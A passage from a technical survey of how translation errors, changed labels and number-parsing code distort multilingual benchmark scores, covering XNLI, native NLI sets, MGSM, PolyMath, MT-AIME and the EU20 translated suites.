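Lost word overlap explains less in some languages than in others. Agrawal, Fazili and Jyothi (2024), in *Translation Errors Significantly Impact Low-Resource Languages in Cross-Lingual Learning*, looked for outright translation errors by comparing a model's accuracy on XNLI's human translations with its accuracy on machine translations of the same English items. If the human translations are accurate, the two scores should be about the same. The table shows the results for XLM-R trained on the original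 English data, with machine translations from Google's translation service. The model's accuracy in English was 89.3%.

| Language | Human translation | Human translation, put back into English by machine | Machine translation | Machine translation, put back into English by machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 84.8 | 84.4 | 85.9 | 86.8 |
| French | 83.5 | 83.7 | 85.3 | 86.6 |
| Hindi | 77.2 | 79.2 | 82.1 | 85.1 |
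| Urdu | 74.0 | 73.6 | 81.8 | 84.8 |
| Swahili | 72.7 | 71.9 | 77.3 | 83.6 |

Agrawal and colleagues subtract the better of the two human-translation scores from the last column. The difference is 2.0 points for Spanish and 2.9 for French, but 5.9 for Hindi, 10.8 for Urdu and 10.9 for Swahili. This doesn't by itself prove that the human translators made errors, because machine translation is usually more literal and so keeps more of the English word overlap, which helps a model trained on English. But the differences for Urdu and Swahili were still 9.2 and 10.5 points after XLM-R was trained on back-translated English, which should have removed much of this advantage.

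More direct evidence comes from native speakers, who labelled 200 random pairs each in English, Hindi and Urdu. Their labels matched the originals for 90.5% of the English pairs, but only 66.5% of the professionally translated Hindi pairs and 60% of the Urdu ones. Google's translations preserved the labels better, with matches of 80% in Hindi and 71% in Urdu. In one Urdu item, the premise "that was a pretty scary day" became "it was a beautiful day", because the translator took "pretty" for an adjective and dropped "scary". The hypothesis, that the day was relaxing, therefore no longer contradicts the premise.

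The same test on MLQA showed almost no difference for Hindi questions. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that classification tasks like XNLI are more vulnerable because the translators do not know the label and translate each sentence separately. MLQA's translators could see the sentence that contained the answer.

Htet and Dras (2025) measured how better translation affects scores on *Myanmar XNLI*, a Burmese version of XNLI. Local researchers and students first translated all 10,000 distinct sentences of XNLI. People who speak Burmese at home and use English professionally then revised their work. The first group had translated "Indians" as people from India even where the text may have meant Native Americans, and had translated "the whole nine yards" word for word. The revision raised every model's score under every transfer method, but XLM-R's zero-shot accuracy rose by 0.3 points while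 that of DeBERTa, an English encoder used for translate-test, rose by 2.6. Poor translation can therefore distort comparisons between models or methods as well as between languages.

Htet and Dras also repeated the labelling check after translation. Each of their four annotators matched fewer of the original labels in Burmese than in English.

| Study | Translation | Match in English | Match in translation | Difference |
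|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conneau and colleagues | French, human | 85% | 83% | 2 |
| Htet and Dras | Burmese, human | 71.25% | 63.25% | 8 |
| Agrawal and colleagues | Hindi, machine | 90.5% | 80% | 10.5 |
| Agrawal and colleagues | Urdu, machine | 90.5% | 71% | 19.5 |
| Agrawal and colleagues | Hindi, human | 90.5% | 66.5% | 24 |
| Agrawal and colleagues | Urdu, human | 90.5% | 60% | 30.5 |

In the English column, between a tenth and almost a third of the labels fail to match before any translation, because people disagree about what follows from a sentence. A mismatch in Urdu is therefore not always a translation error. The two Urdu annotators also agreed with each other much less than the English ones did, and most of their disagreements were over whether a pair was neutral. The last column measures label changes better than the raw match rate does, though it still partly reflects annotators'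 hesitation over awkward sentences.

It remains unclear how much of XNLI's language gap comes from bad translation. Agrawal and colleagues argue that earlier work greatly overestimated the gap. In the scores they treat as corrected, the last column of their comparison, XLM-R's gap in Swahili falls from 16.6 points to 5.7. But the model reads English in that condition, so the score is little evidence of how well it understands Swahili. When it reads machine-translated Swahili, the gap is still 12.0 points. With machine-translated Urdu, the gap falls from 15.3 points to 7.5. Bad translation may thus account for about half of the Urdu gap and a smaller part of the Swahili one, if machine-translated text is a fair substitute for good human translation.

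### Extensions and native pairs

Later datasets extend XNLI's design to many more languages. *AmericasNLI* (2021) is a parallel set in ten Indigenous languages of the Americas, and AfriXNLI covers African languages. Without further training, XLM-R did poorly on AmericasNLI, though better than always choosing the most frequent label. Translation-based methods did better, which surprised the researchers because the translation systems for these languages were poor. The findings on word overlap make that result harder to interpret, since both the test items and some of the training text were translations.

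Heredia, Etxaniz and colleagues (2024), in *XNLIeu*, made three Basque datasets. The first is a machine translation of XNLI, and the second is that translation corrected by professional translators. For the third, they chose 207 premises from recent Basque news and asked native speakers to write a hypothesis for each label, which gave 621 pairs. They told the writers to avoid well-known giveaways, such as using "not" to make a contradiction.

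| Model | Machine-translated | Corrected | Native |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R large, trained on English | 75.4 | 81.1 | 73.8 |
| XLM-R large, trained on machine-translated Basque | 79.9 | 83.8 | 76.4 |
| Latxa 7B, prompted | 47.8 | 50.9 | 53.3 |
| BLOOM 7.1B, prompted | 47.5 | 49.5 | 49.8 |
| XGLM 7.5B, prompted | 46.7 | 48.1 | 46.5 |

Correction mattered because machine translation had reversed the meaning of some sentences, such as turning "I live off campus" into "I don't live off campus". The trained encoders scored 7 to 12 points lower on the native set than on the corrected translation. The advantage of translate-train over zero-shot transfer was also about two points smaller on average on the native set, which would be expected if part of that advantage came from both training and testing on translated text.

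The drop has several possible causes. The native pairs contain more references to Basque culture, and their writers avoided cues to the label that XNLI still contains. Translating the premise and hypothesis separately reduces the word overlap between them but leaves other shortcuts intact. Conneau and colleagues found that a translation of "no", "not" or "never" was among the two strongest signs of a contradiction in every language. In the corrected Basque translation, the word "ez" ("no" or "not") makes up 1.61% of the words in contradictions and 0.58% of those in entailments. In the native contradictions, the figure is only 0.45%. An encoder that has learned this shortcut from English will do better on the translated set than on the native one, even if the two sets are otherwise equally hard for it.

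Later sets described as native have used language models to write some or all of the text. For *SEA-NLI*, Chomphooyod, Ngui and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 generate pairs from Wikipedia topics, in English and in one language for each of eight Southeast Asian countries. Native speakers then checked the pairs and changed 8.9% of the labels. Many items depend on local knowledge. For example, "Dan bought a Golden Pillow from a Thai fruit stall" implies that Dan did not buy bedding, because Golden Pillow is a variety of durian.

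Chomphooyod and colleagues tested 17 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash. On the normal items, the average F1 score was 81.9 in the regional languages and 84.1 in English, a gap of only 2.2 points. On a harder set, the scores were 70.3 and 70.9, a gap of 0.6. The difference between the two sets was much larger, at more than 11 points both in the regional languages and in English. However, one of the filters used to select difficult items checked for clues in the English wording, which may have made the English versions harder than the others and so hidden part of the language gap.

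In *Lost in Translation, Found in Other Benchmarks*, Keinan and Tsarfaty (2026) built the Hebrew set HEntailment from five Hebrew collections of questions, summaries and paraphrases that people had already annotated for other purposes. Every premise is original Hebrew text. An entailed hypothesis may be a summary of the premise, or a question and its answer that a language model has merged into one statement. For contradictions, a program changes a detail such as a name or a number, and a language model discards unsuitable edits. Neutral hypotheses come from other documents on similar topics. The test set has 12,613 pairs. Two native speakers labelled a sample of 315 pairs, and their labels agreed well with the automatic ones.

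Keinan and Tsarfaty then trained models on native pairs and tested them on translated ones, and vice versa. The main translated set was HebNLI, a machine translation of MultiNLI. They scored the models by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three labels, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each of the six generative models had a baseline score from prompting alone.

Training on native pairs from three of the five Hebrew sources raised the average HebNLI score by 0.06 to 0.08, but training on pairs from one of the summary collections lowered it by 0.11. After training on HebNLI, the three models with the lowest starting scores on the native pairs gained 0.01 to 0.19, while the three strongest lost 0.26 to 0.29. Nearly all of the loss was on neutral pairs. The strong models labelled 2% to 3% of these as contradictions before training and 59% to 75% afterwards.

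Keinan and Tsarfaty conclude that translated and native data cannot replace each other. This is a fair practical warning, but their experiment doesn't isolate translation as the cause. HEntailment's neutral hypotheses come from other documents, whereas MultiNLI's crowd workers wrote theirs while looking at the premise. The models may therefore have learned a different boundary between "neutral" and "contradiction", and the researchers say they did not test which boundary is better. Translated sets can also be inconsistent with each other. Training on a second translated Hebrew set, LCHAIM, lowered the models' average HebNLI score by 0.034. To isolate the effect of translation, the translated and native sets would have to follow the same rules for writing hypotheses, as the Spanish set of 2020 did.

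### Premise and hypothesis in different languages

XNLI has every sentence in 15 languages, so a premise in one language can be paired with a hypothesis in another, such as Urdu with Bulgarian. Conneau and colleagues counted more than 1.5 million possible combinations but did not use them. These pairs are useful for studying shortcuts because their sentences share few words apart from names, so a model has to match their meanings to classify them correctly.

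In *Evaluating Multilingual and Code-Switched Alignment in LLMs via Synthetic Natural Language Inference*, Abdaljalil, Serpedin and colleagues (2025) ran a test of this kind on six open models, using artificial sentence pairs instead of XNLI. They filled logical templates with nouns, machine-translated the sentences from English into Arabic, French, German, Hindi and Swahili, and prompted the models with all 36 language combinations. They report that mixing languages does not harm accuracy and can improve it.

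The scores are weak evidence of an improvement. Guessing would get a third of the items right, and most of the models scored close to that. Gemma 7B rose from 17.0% with both sentences in English to 32.9% with a Hindi hypothesis, which is only chance level. A score of 17% on three equally common labels suggests a strong bias toward a wrong answer, or replies that the scoring program could not read because it required an exact match with the label. Llama 3 8B stayed near 30% in every language combination.

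Only Fanar 9B, an Arabic-focused model, was clearly better than chance. Its accuracy fell from 65.1% on all-English pairs to between about 43% and 59% when the premise was in English and the hypothesis was in another language. The experiment does not separate the effect of mixing languages from errors in the machine translation. Abdaljalil and colleagues checked the translations only by having another model compare sentence meanings, which can miss a changed quantifier that reverses the label.

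### What carries over to prompted models

Most of these findings come from encoders trained on hundreds of thousands of English pairs. The effect of wrong labels should carry over to prompted models, because any model that correctly judges a mistranslated pair is marked wrong if the copied label no longer fits. In Basque, correcting the machine translation raised prompted models' scores by 1.4 to 3.1 points and encoders' scores by 2.2 to 5.7. The prompted models' smaller gain fits the formula for changed labels, in which they lower weaker models' scores less.

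There is much less evidence on word overlap and other shortcuts. The three prompted models in the Basque study scored about the same on native and translated pairs, with differences between −1.6 and +2.4 points. Heredia and colleagues attribute this to prompted models not having learned a bias from training examples. But these models answered only about half of the items correctly, and with 621 native pairs a difference of four points could be due to chance. Developers have also fine-tuned general language models on English NLI collections, as Keinan and Tsarfaty note, so a model may have learned the shortcuts before anyone prompts it.

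The old ranking of transfer methods applies only partly to models that receive no training on the task. Translate-train has no counterpart for these models, but a user can still apply translate-test by translating an item into English before prompting, which raised Llama 2 Chat's average on Belebele by 13 points. None of the NLI studies described here compares translate-test with direct prompting on both native and translated pairs.

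Current models have been tested on native text. On the 315 Hebrew pairs that the annotators labelled, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite reached a macro-F1 of 0.788 and GPT-5.4 mini 0.728, compared with 0.822 and 0.890 for the two people. Those scores do not show whether the models would have scored higher or lower on a translation of the same pairs. The Spanish set that Artetxe and colleagues released would allow such a test because it has the same items in original Spanish and in translated English.

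## Mathematics problems: translation errors and number parsing in MGSM

MGSM, the most widely used multilingual mathematics test, had faults in both its translations and its marking. Unlike an NLI label, which depends on a reader's judgment, the answer to a mathematics problem is a number that stays correct in every language as long as the translation keeps the quantities and the relations between them. Marking should also be simple, since a program only has to compare two numbers.

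MGSM contains 250 problems from GSM8K, an English collection, in English, Bengali, Chinese, French, German, Japanese, Russian, Spanish, Swahili, Telugu and Thai. All the answers are whole numbers. In November 2025, Peter and colleagues, a team at Google, ran 11 models once on each problem, using the prompts and marking code from a public notebook on the data-science site Kaggle. The prompt, written in the language of the problem, asks for the reasoning steps and then a last line with "Answer:" (in French "Réponse:") and a whole number. Six of the 11 models scored lower in French than in both Swahili and Telugu, although French has far more digital text, so the researchers examined the test itself.

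### Errors in the problems

In one English problem, a glass costs $5 but "every second glass" costs 60% of that. The German version has "jedes weitere Glas", which means "each additional glass". Ten glasses would cost $40 under the English rule (five at $5 and five at $3) but $32 under the German one (one at $5 and nine at $3), so the correct answer to the German problem is marked wrong. In other German items, the translator dropped "not" from a question about how many girls are not in the girl scouts, turned "round to the nearest dollar" into "round up", and turned "5 less" into "5 times less". These sentences look normal in German, so a proofreader without the English would have little reason to object.

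Some errors do not lower a model's score. In a problem about daily walks, "Tuesday" became "Thursday", which strictly speaking makes the problem unsolvable, but most models still gave the intended answer. Peter and colleagues found this error only by reading the item themselves.

The English source also has faults, and the researchers reworded 22 of its 250 problems. One says that Adrien earns $40,000, 30% more than Lylah, and asks for their total salary after both get a 40% raise. The listed answer, $95,200, is right only if Lylah earns 30% less than Adrien, which is a different amount. Another asks how many quilt blocks a man of 34 has if he has collected four a year since he was 23. The answer could be 44 or 48, depending on whether both the first and the last year count. Such faults affect all languages, so they change the language gap much less than translation errors do. With the extraction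 rule unchanged, the corrections raised English scores by only 0.8 to 2.8 points.

### Reading the number

The Kaggle code extracts the answer in five steps:

1. If the word for "Answer" does not appear in the reply, return nothing.
2. Keep only the text after the last place where it appears.
3. Delete all commas.
4. Find every run of digits, allowing one point in each, and take the last.
5. If the result contains a point, delete the zeros at the end and then the point, if it is now last.

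This works for English, where "2,000" becomes 2000 and "14.00" becomes 14. But French uses a comma as the decimal mark, and models writing in French often put a point or a space between thousands. If a reply ends with "Réponse: 2.000", meaning two thousand, step 3 has no comma to delete, step 4 returns 2.000, and step 5 removes the zeros and the point, which leaves 2. For a price of "14,00", step 3 deletes the comma and the result is 1400.

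Bengali has its own digits, so a model may write the answer to the egg problem, 31, as ৩১. Python's pattern for a digit matches digits in any script, so step 4 finds the number. The code then compares it with "31" as text and marks the reply wrong because the characters differ.

Peter and colleagues replaced this rule with one that takes the last number anywhere in the reply, including any points, commas and spaces inside it. The new rule drops ",00" or ".00" from the end of the number and deletes the remaining separators. They also converted Bengali digits one by one.

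| End of the reply | Intended value | Kaggle rule | Revised rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer: 2,000 | 2000 | 2000 | 2000 |
| Réponse: 2.000 | 2000 | 2 | 2000 |
| Réponse: 2 000 | 2000 | 000 | 2000 |
| Réponse: 14,00 | 14 | 1400 | 14 |
| উত্তর: ৩১ | 31 | ৩১ | 31 |
| Answer: 14.0 | 14 | 14 | 140 |

The last row shows that the revised rule can fail where the old one worked. It would cause serious errors on a test with fractional answers, because it would turn 2.5 into 25. Peter and colleagues say the rule works well on MGSM but would need revision for other tasks.

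### French and Bengali scores after each repair

The researchers scored every model with both the old and the new rule on both the original and the corrected problems, so the two effects can be separated. GPT-5's French score rose from 80.0% to 90.0% with the new rule alone, and to 98.4% when the problems were also corrected. Together, these gains closed nearly all of its French gap.

| French score | As released | New extraction rule | Corrected problems as well | Gain from extraction | Gain from corrections |
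|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.0 | 90.0 | 98.4 | 10.0 | 8.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.4 | 91.2 | 98.8 | 8.8 | 7.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.4 | 91.2 | 100.0 | 2.8 | 8.8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 90.8 | 90.8 | 98.4 | 0.0 | 7.6 |

Correcting the faulty problems raised the French scores of all 11 models by similar amounts, between 7.2 and 10.0 points, whereas the new extraction rule added between 0 and 10.0 points, depending on how a model punctuated its numbers. With only the extraction repaired, the four models in the table are within 1.2 points of each other, compared with 10.8 before. On the released test, GPT-5 ranked tenth of 11 in French, behind two much smaller open models, Gemma 3 27B and GPT OSS 20B, mostly because of how it punctuated numbers.

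In Bengali, changing only the extraction rule reversed the order of the two Gemma models. The 27B model rose from 45.2% to 86.4%, and the 12B model from 74.0% to 80.8%. Correcting the problems as well added 4.8 points to each score, but correcting them without changing the rule did not help either model. The larger model evidently used Bengali digits much more often. The Bengali prompt calls for a single number and doesn't specify which digits to use, so answering in Bengali digits was reasonable.

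### How the researchers repaired the problems

To avoid checking all 2,500 translations by hand, Peter and colleagues used models to find the faulty ones. When most of the strong models failed a translated problem, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro translate it again and check that the new version kept all the relevant facts. They then tested the models on the new version. If the models still failed, the researchers repeated the process or, where the English was ambiguous, reworded it by choosing among Gemini's suggestions and editing them by hand. They released the result as MGSM-Rev2.

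The high scores on MGSM-Rev2 are therefore partly a product of the procedure, which kept revising a problem until models could solve it. If a correct and natural Telugu sentence used a construction that current models misread, the language gap should reflect that failure, but this procedure would treat the sentence as faulty and replace it with a model's wording. Translation errors that do not stop models from solving a problem stay in the test unless someone notices them. The tiny gaps measured for the strongest models are thus probably too small, although it is hard to say by how much.

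The gains from the new extraction rule also appear on the original problems, so the selection of items cannot explain them. Errors like the missing "not" are obvious to anyone who compares the two versions. For less obvious errors, a better check would be to have bilingual readers judge a mix of flagged and unflagged translations without knowing which problems the models had failed. Peter and colleagues also warn that models may have trained on the problems, which have been public for years.

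### Gaps that remain

Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 have almost no gaps left between languages on the corrected test, and none of them scores highest in English. Most of the smaller models still have clear gaps, as do DeepSeek's large models in Telugu.

| Model | English | Lowest language | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT OSS 20B | 99.6 | Swahili, 81.2 | 18.4 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 97.2 | Swahili, 85.2 | 12.0 |
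| Gemma 3 27B | 100.0 | Bengali, 91.2 | 8.8 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 97.6 | Telugu, 90.0 | 7.6 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 100.0 | Telugu, 94.4 | 5.6 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 99.2 | Telugu, 94.4 | 4.8 |

These gaps are better evidence than the original ones. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each solve 98.4% of the same Swahili problems, so faulty items cannot explain why GPT OSS 20B solves only 81.2%. The repairs reduced its Swahili gap only from 22.0 to 18.4 points, which suggests that most of the original gap was real.

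### What a ceiling hides

When scores are near 100%, a small gap between languages may only mean that the problems are too easy to reveal a larger one. Suppose a model makes an error in 0.1% of its reasoning steps in English and 0.5% in Thai, and any error makes the final answer wrong. On problems with five steps, it would score 99.5% in English and 97.5% in Thai, a gap of 2 points. On problems with 50 steps, it would score 95.1% and 77.8%, a gap of 17 points. This assumes that the language affects every step. If the model reads the Thai problem and then reasons in English, longer problems would not necessarily widen the gap.

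The highest score a model can reliably reach on a faulty test is below 100%. In February 2025, Son, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Linguistic Generalizability of Test-Time Scaling in Mathematical Reasoning*, listed MGSM scores of 87% to 89% for four models, including GPT-4o mini and o3-mini, and concluded that recent models had saturated the test. Later that year, GPT-5 averaged 92.7% over the 11 languages on the released version and 99.3% on the corrected one. Much of the apparent room for improvement on the released version was therefore out of reach, because a model can't reliably solve mistranslated problems by being better at mathematics.

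Peter and colleagues themselves say that their result does not rule out gaps on harder tests.

### PolyMath

Each of PolyMath's four levels has 125 problems. Wang and colleagues sorted them by how much thought and how much mathematical knowledge they require.

| Level | Sources | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Low | MGSM | 1 |
| Medium | University exercises, Chinese entrance exams, easier competitions | 2 |
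| High | Selective competitions, such as the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) | 4 |
| Top | 100 olympiad problems and 25 from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions | 8 |

If $a_1$ to $a_4$ are a model's accuracies from the low to the top level, its score is

$$\frac{a_1 + 2a_2 + 4a_3 + 8a_4}{15}$$

PolyMath counts one top-level problem as much as eight low-level ones, and the top level accounts for 53% of the score. Translation errors that lower a model's accuracy by ten points at the top level reduce its total score by 5.3 points, while the same drop at the low level reduces it by 0.7. This limits the harm from errors in the MGSM problems, which are at the low level. PolyMath probably inherited those errors because it adopted the problems before anyone had published corrections.

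For the harder levels, mathematicians listed the terms in each problem that had to be translated correctly, and the language experts then corrected GPT-4o's drafts at about eight problems an hour. They found errors affecting the meaning in at most 1.6% of the French drafts, but in 15% to 20% of the Swahili and Thai ones. Uncorrected drafts would therefore have lowered scores most in the languages where models are already likely to be weaker. *PluraMath* (Hämmerl, Dementieva and colleagues, 2026), which extended the test to 18 more languages, still found mistranslations in PolyMath's existing versions, as well as some wrong answers in the English data.

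The best scores in the 2025 paper were 54.6 for Qwen3-235B with reasoning and 52.2 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. English had no consistent advantage on the top-level problems. One leading model solved 40.0% of them in English, 45.6% in Portuguese and 35.2% in Swahili.

More recent scores come from Alibaba's Qwen team, in the model card for Qwen3.5-397B. The card also has results on the 2026 AIME.

| Model | PolyMath | AIME 2026 |
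|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.6 | 90.6 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 79.0 | 93.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 73.3 | 91.3 |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 64.7 | 93.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 62.5 | 96.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 43.1 | 93.3 |

Developers have released stronger models since, but even these scores show that the top level is no longer too hard to be useful. A perfect result on the other three levels would give only 46.7 points, so Gemini 3 Pro must have solved at least 65% of the top-level problems. In 2025, *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?* left this level out because the models it tested did so badly on it.

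The order of the models is harder to explain. GPT-5.2 has the highest AIME score but ranks fifth on PolyMath, and Kimi K2.5 trails Gemini 3 Pro by 38 points on PolyMath despite a slightly better AIME score. All six models scored between 80.9% and 86.3% on another set of olympiad-style questions in the same card, so differences in mathematical skill are unlikely to be the main reason. The models may differ in how well they handle the other languages, or some may have run out of space or given answers in a format the marking program could not read. The card reports only a single average over all languages, which is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

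PluraMath shows how much a limit on reply length can affect results. Wang and colleagues had allowed 65,536 tokens (words or pieces of words), but Hämmerl and colleagues allowed only about 2,000. Under this lower limit, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave an answer in the required format in only about a quarter of its replies. It averaged 6.3 in four high-resource languages and 6.1 in the 18 new ones, so it appeared to have almost no language gap. The average gap over all 27 models was 2.15 points, rising to 4.86 for Amharic and Chuvash. Hämmerl and colleagues conclude that the gap persists. This is plausible, but many of the models scored too low for these figures to indicate its size.

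### MT-AIME

Son and colleagues made MT-AIME2024 by having GPT-4o translate the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME into 55 languages. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so they need no decimal marks or thousands separators, but a model could still write them in Bengali digits.

The researchers checked that the answers and equations had not changed, but that check would not reveal a mistranslated term in the text. Wang and colleagues found meaning errors in 16.8% of GPT-4o's Thai drafts at PolyMath's high level, which includes AIME problems. At that rate, about five of MT-AIME's 30 Thai problems would contain such errors. Some evidence suggests that these errors have little effect on strong models' performance. Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026), in *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, classified by hand the mistakes that a Qwen3 reasoning model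 made on MT-AIME in 11 languages. Most were errors of logic or calculation, and in French, Russian and Thai none came from misunderstanding the problem.

With only 30 problems, each is worth 3.3 points. In early 2025, o3-mini averaged 45.3% across the 55 languages, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points, or less than two problems. Son and colleagues also collected olympiad problems originally written in 11 languages. On these, o3-mini's standard deviation was 16.9 points, presumably in large part because the problems differed between languages.

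One of their experiments suggests that harder problems can reveal language differences. They gave a small reasoning model up to four times as much room to reason. Its English score on MT-AIME rose by about 20 points, while its average in the other languages rose by only 1.9. The English gain amounts to about six problems, so its exact size is uncertain, but the average for the other languages is based on many more answers.

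Scores on MT-AIME are probably close to the maximum by now. All six models in Qwen's table scored above 90% on the 2026 AIME, and the 2024 problems have been public for longer, so later models are more likely to have trained on them. A model that scored 93% would miss only two problems in each language.

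## Machine translation of whole test suites and its quality control

The MMLU part of EU20 has 14,042 items in each of 20 languages. At eight items an hour, the speed of PolyMath's language experts, correcting all of them would take about 35,000 hours. Programs do most of the translation for suites this large, and often most of the checking too.

### From an English item to a translated one

A multiple-choice item has separate fields for the question, the options and the number of the correct option. A program translates the text and copies the number. In their April 2026 audit of EU20, Thellmann and colleagues found that the copied numbers matched the English originals throughout. Deciding whether to translate the question and its options together is harder than copying the number.

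An item might ask for the best ending to "The two sisters were very", with "tired" as one option. Spanish needs the feminine plural "cansadas", but a program that translates the option on its own will probably return the masculine singular "cansado", which doesn't agree with the subject. If another option does fit, a model may choose it on grammar alone.

Grammatical agreement can also reveal the right answer. *Recovered in Translation* (Yukhymenko, Alexandrov and Vechev, 2026) gives an example from Winogrande, an English benchmark in which a model decides which of two nouns fills a gap. In the example, some people worry that wine will ruin the bed and the blanket, but one of the two "was not ruined". The English verb fits both nouns, but in an existing Ukrainian translation it has a neuter ending, which matches "bed" (neuter) and not "blanket" (feminine). The paper's own translation prints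 all the possible endings of the verb in brackets.

Lack of context causes other errors. In Ukrainian translations of MMLU from Global MMLU and the older Okapi suite, Yukhymenko and colleagues found "lifespan" translated as "life cycle" and "aquatic" as "watery". The option "Only I", where "I" is a Roman numeral, was translated as "only me".

EU20 avoided some of this by joining the fields into one text, separated by tags that DeepL leaves unchanged, and splitting the translation afterwards. A language model can take the whole item along with instructions for translating it, but it may also follow instructions in the text instead of translating them. Huang and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini sometimes did this with BenchMAX's instruction-following items.

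One item tells the model not to use the words "mileage" and "fuel", and a marking program searches the reply for them. For the Chinese version, the program must search for the exact words used in the translated prompt. Huang and colleagues put markers around such words before sending the text to Google Translate, then extracted the translations from between the markers. This recovered about 90% of the words, compared with 68% without markers.

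### Four ways to build a suite

| Suite | Translator | Human editing | Choice of the final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Okapi (2023) | ChatGPT | No systematic check at release | None |
| EU20 (2024) | DeepL | No systematic check at release | None |
| BenchMAX (2025) | Google Translate or GPT-4o | Three native speakers edit nearly every item | GPT-4o-mini chooses among the three |
| Yukhymenko and colleagues (2026) | GPT-4o-mini or Gemini 2.0 Flash | None | A model merges or ranks several translations |

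For BenchMAX, a program and a language model checked the editors' work and returned whatever failed, over at least three rounds. Huang and colleagues first asked a fourth person to choose the final version, but this person mostly picked whichever came first. They then used GPT-4o-mini to compare the versions in pairs, presenting each pair in both orders.

Llama 3.1 70B scored 35.8% on the edited science items and 33.7% on unedited Google translations. Editing made a much larger difference on tasks that involve code, raising scores from 47.8% to 69.7% for completing functions and from 23.0% to 44.3% for choosing software tools. Google Translate can't follow an instruction to leave code unchanged, so the scores on unedited items were a poor measure of the model's command of the languages.

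Yukhymenko and colleagues replace the human editors with extra computation. In their ranking method, a model writes several translations of an item. With five translations, a judge model ranks them in five rounds, and their order rotates so that each appears once in every position. The judge then corrects the winner, using the others as reference. This takes 11 model calls per item. Another method takes six calls, five to write the translations and one to merge them.

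They compared their MMLU translations with Global MMLU's by having Gemini 2.5 Flash judge all 14,042 items.

| Language | Pipeline's version better | Equal | Global MMLU's version better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian | 62% | 23% | 14% |
| Romanian | 60% | 22% | 19% |
| Lithuanian | 53% | 23% | 25% |

The new translations are probably better overall, but it is uncertain by how much. Judge models can rate text from their own family higher. When Huang and colleagues used models to judge replies to instructions, DeepSeek-V3 rated its own replies higher and GPT-4o-mini rated GPT-4o's higher. Yukhymenko and colleagues avoided this by choosing a Google model to judge translations from an OpenAI model. Order is another source of bias. In their ranking step, translations in second position received an average rank of 2.1 and those in fifth position 3.9, although rotation should have evened this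 out. Selecting translations by one language model's preferences and then evaluating them with another language model is also circular.

The new translations were judged better, but they had only a small effect on scores. Four small open models scored 0.9 to 2.0 points higher on the new Ukrainian version of MMLU than on the old one. Winogrande scores rose by an average of 3.4 points across eight languages. Yukhymenko and colleagues take such gains as further evidence of quality, but a translation that gives away the answer also raises scores, so a better translation can lower them by removing the leak. This may be why Gemma 3 12B fell from 61.9% to 58.0% on the new Ukrainian Winogrande while the other three models gained.

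For Bulgarian, the researchers compared the pipeline's translations with ones they had made earlier with professional translators. All four models scored higher on the professional translation of Winogrande, by 0.7 to 3.5 points, and three did on that of MMLU. On the other two test sets, scores were higher on the pipeline's translations. The researchers conclude that some languages and benchmarks still need human translators.

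### Ways of checking a translation

Back-translation is the simplest check. A program translates the item back into English, and a person or a program compares the result with the original. This usually reveals a dropped "not", but it misses some errors because translating back reverses them. In EU20's French MMLU, the moral judgment "Wrong" became "Faux", which means factually false. A program could easily translate "Faux" back to "Wrong", and the item would pass.

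COMET is a family of neural networks that predict how people would rate the quality of a translation. Their input is the source text, the translation and, if available, a human reference translation. Versions that work without a reference are called quality estimators. The EU20 studies use xCOMET-XXL, which gives a score from 0 to 1 and can also mark the faulty words. Yukhymenko and colleagues warn that such metrics are inconsistent on longer texts and cannot detect whether an answer option still fits its question.

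Editors also can't tell from a score what to fix. In the MQM scheme (Multidimensional Quality Metrics), a translator marks each faulty stretch of text and gives it a type and a severity. The types include accuracy errors, such as mistranslations and omissions, which change the content, and fluency errors, such as bad grammar or awkward phrasing, which affect how the text reads. An error is major if it changes the meaning or could mislead the reader, and minor if it leaves the meaning intact. Professional marking is expensive, so researchers increasingly have a language model do it.

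### The EU20 audit

The April 2026 audit checked for missing text, then used both COMET and MQM. DeepL had left answer options empty in at least one language for 327 of HellaSwag's 10,042 items. The audit also found a problem with ARC, a set of school science questions with an easy part and a hard part. The worked examples in English prompts come from the same part as the question, but those in other languages come from a mix of both, so scores from prompts with examples are not strictly comparable with English ones.

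Three language models marked errors in each translation, and an error counted if at least two of them marked one of the same type.

| Dataset | Median xCOMET score, by language | Items without errors | Accuracy errors that are major |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 0.97 to 0.98 | 72.6% | 73.9% |
| MMLU | 0.83 to 0.94 | 66.3% | 81.9% |
| TruthfulQA | 0.79 to 0.92 | 65.2% | 75.4% |
| GSM8K | 0.80 to 0.90 | 56.7% | 83.4% |
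| HellaSwag | 0.42 to 0.65 | 19.3% | 87.6% |

The datasets differ far more than the languages do. HellaSwag, whose items describe a scene and offer four continuations, likely did so badly for several reasons. Its items are the longest, with a median translated length of 112 to 183 words compared with 27 to 44 for ARC, and longer texts scored lower within every dataset. The options are often sentence fragments, which DeepL had trouble translating. Many wrong continuations are also deliberately odd. A metric or a model may score that oddness as bad translation, so the true error rate could be lower than the table suggests.

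The audit also compared three translations of MMLU into German, Spanish, French, Italian and Romanian. DeepL's version had the highest median xCOMET score in all five languages, ahead of ChatGPT's version and the human-edited Google translations from Global MMLU, but the differences were at most 0.05. Either DeepL's translations are better than the edited Google ones, or xCOMET gives higher scores to DeepL's style. Thellmann and colleagues think the second explanation is more likely, so a small COMET advantage is poor evidence that one suite is more accurate than another.

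### How much translation errors cost

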